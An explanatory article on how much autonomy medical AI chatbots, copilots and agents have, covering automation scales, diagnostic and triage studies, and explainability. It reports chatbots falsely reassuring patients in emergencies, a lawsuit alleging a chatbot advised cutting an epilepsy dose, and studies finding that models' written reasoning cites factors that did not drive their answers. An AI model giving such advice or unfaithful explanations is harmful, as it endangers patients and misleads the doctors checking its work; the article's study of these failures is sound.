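# Chatbots, Copilots and Agents in High-Stakes Work: Why Medicine Keeps Experts in the Loop

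## What are chatbots, copilots and agents, and who makes the decision in each?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. Current systems use them to answer patients' questions about symptoms, draft doctors' notes and letters, and prepare orders for drugs or tests. The same model can answer a patient directly, advise a professional who decides, or carry out a task that a professional approves beforehand or afterwards. Medicine has mostly kept a clinician between the AI and the patient, but what that clinician does, and when, varies widely between systems.

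### Basic terms

A chatbot replies in conversation to the person who asks, for example with a paragraph about a drug. When that person is a patient, usually no expert sees the answer first. A copilot sits inside a professional's working software, such as a programming editor or a medical record, and suggests or drafts while the professional decides. An agent pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools, meaning other software that the model can call on, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database of test results. An agent preparing tomorrow's clinic might open each patient's record, fetch the latest blood tests, compare them with a guideline and write a summary, choosing each step based on the previous result.

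Clinical decision support is older than LLMs. The term usually means software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations while they make a decision, such as a warning that two drugs interact (the legal definition differs). Traditional systems often only issued such warnings. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* contrasts them with agents that can query records, retrieve guidelines, perform calculations and write structured reports.

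The definition of an agent does not specify how closely a person must watch it. In a short review, *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) lists the marks of a clinical agent as planning towards a goal, using tools and adjusting to intermediate results. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard that a clinic adds when it deploys an agent. An agent may therefore need a person's signature for every order or for none. A decision is autonomous when it takes effect without a person authorising that particular case. An expert is in the loop when a qualified person must authorise each case before the decision takes effect.

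### Levels of automation, from undersea vehicles to office software

Engineers studied how to divide decisions between people and machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people control underwater vehicles remotely and described a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the human afterwards.

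Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the default. If a busy operator does nothing, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

A single scale of automation cannot describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves others to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately. A hospital system might collect and analyse test results with almost no human help while a doctor makes every treatment decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A doctor who used to write prescriptions and now checks a computer's drafts is doing a different task and can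 make different mistakes. Ideas like these also entered engineering practice. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives its own list of automation levels, from high to low, in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard.

Office software raised a further problem because it often has to infer what its user wants. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's incoming email and helped to schedule meetings. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

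The rule behind the choice between acting and waiting comes from decision theory. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does want the service. Let *L* be the loss from acting, again compared with waiting, when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when *p* exceeds a threshold:

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

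If the loss equals the benefit, the program should act once it is more than 50% sure. If the loss is four times the benefit, the threshold rises to 80%, and if it is 99 times the benefit, to 99%. An unwanted calendar window irritates the user for only a second, so LookOut could act on a guess. The same arithmetic gives a far higher threshold for giving a drug, because an unwanted drug can do much more harm. Horvitz's program also shows that one program can wait, ask and act in the same morning, depending on the email.

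"Copilot" became a common product name after GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, introduced GitHub Copilot in 2021. The tool suggested lines of code while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted, changed or ignored them.

### Why product names are a poor guide

Microsoft has since used the name Copilot for all three kinds of tool. It has given the name to a general chatbot and to assistants inside its office programs, and GitHub Copilot now includes an agent that takes on a whole programming task and submits its changes for review.

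Technical vocabulary is not much clearer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes two scales that use the word "consultant" differently. One has a level called "AI as a consultant", where the human is in charge and the AI plays a substantial part only when invoked. The other has a level called "user as a consultant", where the agent takes the initiative and the human gives advice.

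It is similarly unclear from the label "clinical decision support" alone whether a doctor or a patient reads the output. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) also recognises a patient-centred kind, which anyone may use and which can include wearable devices and chatbots.

These systems are better classified by who receives the output, a patient or a professional, and by who authorises the action that follows.

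The recipient matters because only someone with enough knowledge can spot an error. A doctor who reads that a potassium level of 5.8 is harmless has the training to object, but a patient may have asked because she did not know. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* takes account of this by recommending that a chatbot supporting patients avoid giving a specific diagnosis. The chatbot may offer a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, if the user asks for one, but it should refer the user to a professional for the diagnosis itself. These recommendations limit what the chatbot produces but do not put a professional between the answer and the patient, who still decides alone whether to book the appointment.

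Authorisation matters because it determines whether anyone can stop a mistake before it has consequences. Professional bodies have begun to frame their advice around it. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers should establish what function the AI performs, what it may do and what oversight it needs. Providers cannot learn these things from a product's brand name.

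### Five roles for the user

To see the differences, suppose a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for several years asks her clinic to renew the prescription. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat, so somebody should check her recent blood tests first. Last week's test showed a potassium level of 5.8 millimoles per litre, clearly above the normal range, and nobody has acted on it yet. A routine renewal would therefore be an error. This case is hypothetical, but Utah has a real pilot of AI prescription renewals.

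In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They treat this as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. In the renewal example, the user is the doctor.

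At level 1 the user is an operator. The doctor plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request. She opens the record, asks for a summary of the past year's readings and writes the prescription. The agent may propose a step unprompted but carries it out only if she approves. Feng and colleagues apply the "copilot" metaphor to this level and give Microsoft Copilot as an example. They consider the level well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, where inaccurate actions have serious consequences and raise questions of accountability.

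At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The doctor and the agent divide the job, and each can plan and carry out parts of it. The agent gathers blood-pressure readings and test results while the doctor phones the patient about side effects. The doctor can edit the agent's plan or draft and take over any part at any time. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator (not to be confused with their "operator" at level 1), an agent that uses a web browser, at this level.

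The user becomes a consultant at level 3. The agent now leads the task and consults the doctor for her knowledge and preferences, such as how old a potassium test may be before she wants a new one. She can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its work directly or take over the task.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the doctor only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs her consent. It reads the record, chooses the dose and duration, fills in the prescription and asks her to approve or reject it. Feng and colleagues see this level as ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open two problems that directly affect prescriptions. Users may lose interest and approve everything, and an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential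 enough to need approval.

At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read a log of what the agent has done and press an emergency switch that shuts it off. The agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy, and the doctor finds out afterwards if she reads the log. She cannot correct this one renewal through the agent, because the switch stops all of its activity. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except where the material is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors the agent alone would avoid.

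*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, uses the five roles to rate agents' autonomy and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

### The clinical gradient from A0 to A4

The five roles describe how much a user takes part in the work, but for a hospital it usually matters more who releases the order. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu (2026) build a five-level scale for medicine around that question. At A0 the system only supplies information, and at A1 it also recommends a decision. At A2 it prepares an action that a human must confirm. At A3 it acts by itself within fixed bounds, and at A4 it manages care by itself and adapts as it goes.

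Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and action within a clinic's workflow, not to a product as a whole. One program could summarise a record at A0 and prepare a prescription at A2 for the same patient. The level depends on whether the system has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises the particular case. Liu and Liu also consider how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead in time the system's actions reach, and whether its scope can change.

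Here is the lisinopril renewal at each level, with the missed potassium result as the error that somebody needs to stop.

| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does | Who can stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the current dose, recent blood-pressure readings and test results | Reads them, decides and writes the prescription | The clinician, if she notices the potassium result |
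| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a renewal for 90 days | Weighs the recommendation and writes the prescription, or declines to | The clinician, before any order exists |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in the complete prescription and holds it | Reviews this patient's case, then signs, changes or rejects the order | The clinician, at the moment of signing |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy if the case fits the clinic's rules, and passes other cases to a clinician | Sets the rules beforehand, handles the exceptions and audits a sample later | Before release, only the rules; afterwards a pharmacist, the patient or an auditor |
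| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure over months: renews, adjusts doses, orders tests and revises the plan | Sets goals and limits, monitors results and can suspend the system | Before each action, only the system's own limits; afterwards anyone who notices the trend in time |

Liu and Liu single out two boundaries on this scale. One, which they call the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare orders that are ready to execute. The clinician decides on both sides of it, but a mistake takes less effort at A2. At A1, a doctor who follows bad advice still has to open the order form, choose the drug and enter the dose, and she may look at the test results along the way. At A2, the wrong prescription is already prepared and she only has to click to approve it. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation at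 A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs forty renewals in one batch at the end of the day, without opening them, has authorised them explicitly, but her authorisation is hardly informed or specific to each case.

The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3, where the system may act without anyone authorising the case at the time. People decide on the rule instead of on each patient's case. Suppose the clinic lets the system renew lisinopril whenever the last blood pressure was below 140/90 and the record contains a potassium test from the past year. Our patient qualifies. She had a test last week, and the rule doesn't check the value of the result. A hurried doctor at A2 might miss one abnormal result, but a badly written rule at A3 misses every such result until somebody audits the renewals. A well-written rule catches these results every time.

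Liu and Liu present the gradient as a proposal. They apply it to documented systems and hypothetical cases to show how the classification works, but they state that this does not establish reliability or the safety of delegated action. An independent test is still needed to find out whether two hospitals would give the same system the same level. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a clinic may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2.

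Other medical schemes set similar limits on software. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has an advisory level at which software may recommend a treatment plan but needs a dentist's explicit approval and cannot carry out anything itself. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes an "automation scope of practice", which Liu and Liu also adapt. Under this approach, an institution splits its workflow into tasks and rates each one by clinical risk, urgency, how easily a person can verify the output and how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Summarising a record falls into a low-risk tier, while high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify stay with the physician.

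AMIA uses a simpler, three-part division. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the AI's output before any action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if necessary. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without review. An A2 renewal has a human in the loop. An A3 renewal could have a human on or out of the loop, depending on whether anyone is watching the renewals as they go out.

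### How an agent can have closer supervision than a chatbot

The two main scales can give the same system ratings that seem to conflict. For example, suppose an agent reads a patient's record, checks the test results, selects a dose and fills in the prescription without help, then waits for a doctor's signature. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, it is at level 4 of 5 because the doctor only approves. On the clinical gradient, it is at A2, below the delegation boundary, because no prescription goes out without the doctor's signature. Both ratings are correct, since the agent is highly autonomous in how it does the work but has no authority to release the result.

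Now suppose the patient skips the clinic and asks a general chatbot whether she can keep taking lisinopril with a potassium level of 5.8. The chatbot cannot prescribe, and she alone decides what to do next. Feng and colleagues count anyone who makes the initial request as a user, whatever that person knows, so she is an operator at level 1. On the clinical gradient, its answer would rank no higher than A1 because the chatbot executes nothing. The chatbot therefore has low autonomy on both scales. Yet if it wrongly reassures her, she keeps taking the tablets and no clinician has a chance to object. The agent in the clinic has more tools, takes more steps and ranks higher on both scales, but a doctor checks its work before it reaches her.

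Scales of autonomy measure how much a system does without a person, but not whether the person who remains is competent to catch its mistakes. A classification of chatbots, copilots and agents therefore has to consider who receives the system's output as well as who has the authority to act.

According to *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, many medical agents can take only predefined actions and need explicit human approval for any high-impact action. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) proposes an "AI Resident", modelled on a doctor in training, that prepares packages of low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review, with links to its sources. Zhai calls this supervision "human-on-the-loop", but AMIA's scheme uses that phrase for an AI that acts independently, so here too the description of the workflow is more informative than the label.

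Where the check belongs depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which is a design choice, from whether anyone can reverse it, which depends on the action itself. The clinic can cancel the lisinopril renewal without harm until the patient collects it, but after she has swallowed the tablets it can only repeat the blood test and treat what it finds. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence steps rather than relying on a nominal review at the end. It also treats drafting a set of orders for approval as a different level of agency from placing them.

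A clinic can also remove this supervision without changing the agent's model, tools or access to the record. Switching off the signature step for lisinopril renewals, for example, moves the agent from A2 to A3.

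## Why is a high diagnostic score not enough to let an AI act alone?

The best recent AI systems diagnose very well. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated electronic health record. MIRA questions a patient by text chat, orders blood tests and scans, reads the results, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, books operations and arranges hospital admission. No doctor approves any of these steps, but the orders don't reach real patients.

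The cases came from the records of real patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. A second LLM played the patient and answered only from the history in the hospital's notes. Across 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians, given the same cases and simulated patient, reached 78.1%, and a separate group of six doctors with mixed experience reached 71.1%. MIRA planned its steps with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a version built on a current model might well do better.

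The physicians may have been at some disadvantage because the simulation listed 246 laboratory tests individually, without the ready-made panels that doctors normally order. Users could request several tests at once, but picking them out of the list probably takes a person more effort than it takes software. The board-certified physicians requested 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA requested 51.1%.

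AMIE is Google's system for diagnostic conversations with patients. Researchers also compared it with 21 primary care physicians over 100 simulated cases, each lasting several visits, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). AMIE matched the physicians on the accuracy of treatment and the choice of tests, and did better in some respects. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, called both systems technical advances but stressed that they are research developments that no hospital has deployed.

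Results like these make it hard to argue that a doctor must stay in the loop because AI lacks medical knowledge. It is harder to know whether that knowledge leads to safe action for a real patient.

### What happens when ordinary people ask

A patient at home has to describe the problem, understand the chatbot's reply and decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested whether LLMs help people do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

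The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone had to say what care they would seek and which conditions they had in mind.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
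|---|---|---|
| The LLMs alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with an LLM, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Even when tested without users, the models were far better at naming a condition than at judging how urgently it needed care.

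Information went missing at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% of the time when they were given the whole scenario. Users often left out necessary details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added any further symptoms.

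Users also missed correct suggestions that the models had given. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

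Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the user. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about MIRA, which was also tested with an LLM playing the patient. When Ferber and colleagues rephrased questions to the simulated patient, the content of its answers stayed the same 99.4% of the time. That consistency makes the comparison with physicians fair, but a frightened person in an emergency department may forget a symptom or contradict herself.

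The trial has limits. The participants were acting out a scenario and felt no pain or fear, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

### Chatbots and emergencies

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, and undertriage means advising less urgent care than the condition requires. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published a test of its triage, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another with test results and examination findings. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a friend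 or relative played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). It also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of responses to problems that needed no doctor, though it never sent these patients to the emergency department.

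The chatbot's 33 errors came from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. The chatbot made no such error in a further 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, so the results do not show that it misses half of all emergencies.

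The format of the test also affects how much undertriage it measures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports new tests on the same emergency cases. Undertriage was 17% with the original format, 50% when the models answered in their own words, and 21% when they read a message in a patient's style but had to answer with a single letter. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage had recommended same-day care. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report back, and a one-exchange test cannot show what would have happened next.

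OpenAI gave a similar reply. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026), a spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that OpenAI continually updates the model. The company has since changed the product, announcing a dedicated space called Health in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

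Newer models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These rates are rough because each is based on only 50 answers, and they can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's because the questions were different. Even so, a chatbot that falsely reassures about one in twelve seriously ill people is poorly suited to working unsupervised.

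### What a diagnostic score leaves out

Real patients differ from test cases. Every patient in MIRA's diagnostic comparison had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues left out patients who were admitted with a completely different initial diagnosis, and those whose records lacked essential scans or test results. This was sensible because nobody could have diagnosed them from an incomplete record. But an emergency department also has to deal with the misleading cases, and with many people who have nothing seriously wrong.

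Suppose 1,000 people arrive with abdominal pain and 50 of them have appendicitis. A system that recognises 98.6% of appendicitis cases, as MIRA did, will find 49 of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses appendicitis in 5% of the other 950, it adds about 48 false diagnoses, so roughly half of the people it would send to surgery don't need it. The 5% is invented because MIRA's diagnostic test included nobody whose pain turned out to be harmless, so the real figure can't be calculated from it.

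Another difficulty is that a chatbot used at home has no doctor to examine the patient. MIRA could request physical examination results and receive what a doctor had written after pressing on the patient's abdomen or listening to her chest. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and examination findings to their scenarios, ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%.

More data did not always help. The chatbot sent every patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to the emergency department when given symptoms alone, but undertriaged 5 of 16 when also given laboratory results. In one scenario about a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in none when the scenario included normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

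A diagnostic score also doesn't measure omissions, the necessary steps that a system fails to take. MIRA requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures that the hospital had recorded, and so left out almost half. This doesn't show that doctors would have done better, since the board-certified physicians requested only 38.3%, and a hospital's records are an imperfect guide to what each patient needed. But it does show that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee complete care. In the lisinopril example, an agent could correctly identify high blood pressure, choose the usual dose and still harm the patient because it never checked her potassium. Omissions are also hard for a supervisor to spot, because a log of an agent's actions doesn't include the tests it failed to order.

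Some wrong answers come with persuasive reasons. In the asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. It then advised him to wait, on the grounds that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. A doctor would recognise the mistake, but a patient could easily take the explanation as a sign of careful thought. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

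The stakes rise further when a treatment can't be undone. By the rule for acting or waiting in the previous section, a system that is right 87.8% of the time should act on its diagnosis only if the harm from a wrong action is less than about seven times the benefit of a right one (0.878 / 0.122 ≈ 7.2). A short course of antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection may well pass that test, but removing part of the pancreas for a suspected cancer does not. The physicians' 78.1% gives a lower limit of about 3.6, which is one reason hospitals look for confirmation before major surgery, whoever made the diagnosis.

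Patients can also take irreversible steps on their own. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who took less of her prescribed epilepsy drug. The family says the chatbot advised her to do so. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026) describes another suit, which accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. Both are allegations, and they don't show how often such harm occurs.

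### How many safe cases are enough?

Developers often report that a trial produced no serious harm. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the trial. Suppose each case carries the same independent probability *p* of serious harm. The probability that *n* cases in a row pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

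(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases would be less than 5%.

An AI that causes no harm in 100 cases could still have a harm rate of 3%. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reported that supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons when AMIE was used with 100 real patients in a clinic. That is encouraging, but this result alone cannot rule out that one conversation in 33 would need to be stopped.

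The same applies to MIRA's safety results. A physician reviewed its prescribing for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys and no drugs the patient was allergic to. The true rate of each error could still be as high as about 5%. In a separate experiment, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, but its true miss rate could be as high as about 8%.

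Showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without serious harm, or about 47,000 cases if one of them is harmful. Even a rate that low matters when a product has many users. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. If the advice seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of those 200 million people, it would harm 20,000 people a week.

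The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future patients and that somebody would notice the harm. Benchmark cases are often not independent. The 128 error-free responses about textbook emergencies would give an upper limit of 2.3%, but they came from variations on only four conditions. Running the same stroke scenario another thousand times would reveal very little about a rare disease that was not in the test.

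### When the alternative is no care at all

This evidence concerns the AI's failures, but a patient who cannot see a doctor has to compare the AI with whatever else is available. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, argues in the Los Angeles Times that high costs and a shortage of doctors leave many Americans with a choice between AI and nothing. He describes patients who cannot refill an essential drug and urinary infections that spread to the kidneys because nobody treated them in time. Zikry works for a company that uses AI to provide care, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the unmet need he describes is real.

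Existing services make mistakes too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111 online, the health service's rule-based symptom checker in England. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies in the test. NHS 111 recognised four. For the fifth, a sudden and dangerous rise of pressure in the eye, it recommended a call with a nurse instead of immediate hospital care. Five cases are far too few to rank the services, but they show that an AI's errors are hard to interpret without comparing them with those of existing services.

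The Oxford trial tests the access argument fairly directly because its control group had no doctor either. Those people searched the web or relied on what they knew, and they did at least as well as the people with an LLM. The trial therefore does not support the idea that 2024 chatbots improve on an ordinary search. Newer models might, and the trial did not cover people who need a prescription, which a search engine cannot provide.

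Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 people with an emergency all follow the advice of a chatbot that sends 92 of them to hospital. If 60 would have gone without it, 32 more people get the care they need, but if 95 would have gone, three fewer do. The same chatbot could therefore save lives where doctors are scarce but lead to more deaths where people can easily reach one.

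Poor access to care does not make weak evidence acceptable. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* in the Hindustan Times, Rajiva Gupta, a physician in India, warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor and notes that systems validated elsewhere may not suit Indian patients. He would automate low-risk administrative work first and extend AI to clinical tasks only after local testing. Zikry is more optimistic about what AI can do, but he also wants independent evidence of safety and effectiveness before a clinical system is used.

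How much evidence an AI system needs depends on what it is compared with. If an existing service seriously harms one patient in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 cases without serious harm to show that an AI is no worse. Where people go untreated, harm is much more common, and a far smaller trial could show whether the AI helps. Zikry gives the example of heart failure, which kills more than half of patients within five years. He writes that only 1% of patients receive the recommended combination of drugs.

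## Can an AI explain its advice well enough for a doctor to check it?

If a good diagnostic score does not justify letting an AI act alone, a doctor has to check its advice. She could work through the whole case herself, but the AI would then save her no time. Examining the reasons for the advice is quicker, but it depends on the system's explainability, the degree to which a person can learn why it gave a particular output.

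### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for four different things.

A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Doctors have long used scoring systems of this kind, which add up points for facts such as age and test results. A computer can also learn one from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a method that searches for the set of rules with the lowest value of

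error + λ × number of rules

where the error is the share of training cases that the rules get wrong. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The rules are the whole calculation, so a doctor can see everything the model does. She cannot see from them whether a pattern in the data reflects a cause of disease. Short rules also suit inputs that mean something by themselves, such as a potassium level, much better than the pixels of a scan.

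Developers use feature attribution to estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to the output of a black box, a model too complicated to read. For an X-ray, the software typically calculates how the output would change if each part of the image changed slightly, then colours the image to match, producing a heat map. Rudin points out that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. A heat map may also highlight the wrong area. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

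Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is text in which an LLM sets out steps towards its answer. A doctor can read it easily and dispute its steps. But the model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer.

Cited evidence consists of sources that the doctor can open. The software searches a collection of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, passes the relevant extracts to an LLM, and links the LLM's answer to them. The doctor can confirm that a source exists and read it. She still has to judge whether the answer follows from the source and applies to her patient.

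### Does written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this with six LLMs and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered the questions and cited clinical concepts as the basis for each answer. The researchers deleted these concepts one at a time from the question and asked it again. If the answer stayed the same, they counted the deleted concept as cited but unused.

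Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when they were missing. In one question about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. It kept its answer without the facial features but changed it without the heart defect.

This test probably exaggerates the problem. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised blood marker of heart damage. Any two of these findings may be enough to diagnose a heart attack, so deleting one may not change the answer, even if the model used all three. Easy questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer, which could explain the oddest result, that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models take shortcuts on easy questions and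 justify them afterwards, and their data fit both explanations. They call their evidence behavioural because they did not examine the models' internal workings. The six models they tested did not include the strongest current ones.

A doctor cannot assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Earlier experiments cited by Bolla and colleagues found that a chain of thought can misrepresent why a model chose its answer. A second opinion from another model may not help much either. Pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, although differences in wording may explain part of that gap.

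Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful if it contains claims that the doctor can check. In the asthma scenario from the previous section, for example, a doctor could catch ChatGPT Health's mistake by reading its explanation, even if the explanation didn't reflect how the system arrived at its advice.

### Should medicine insist on readable models?

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be a readable model, so nobody would need the black box. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

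She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Her main example comes from US courts, where a commercial program called COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, is about as accurate. Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% with three.

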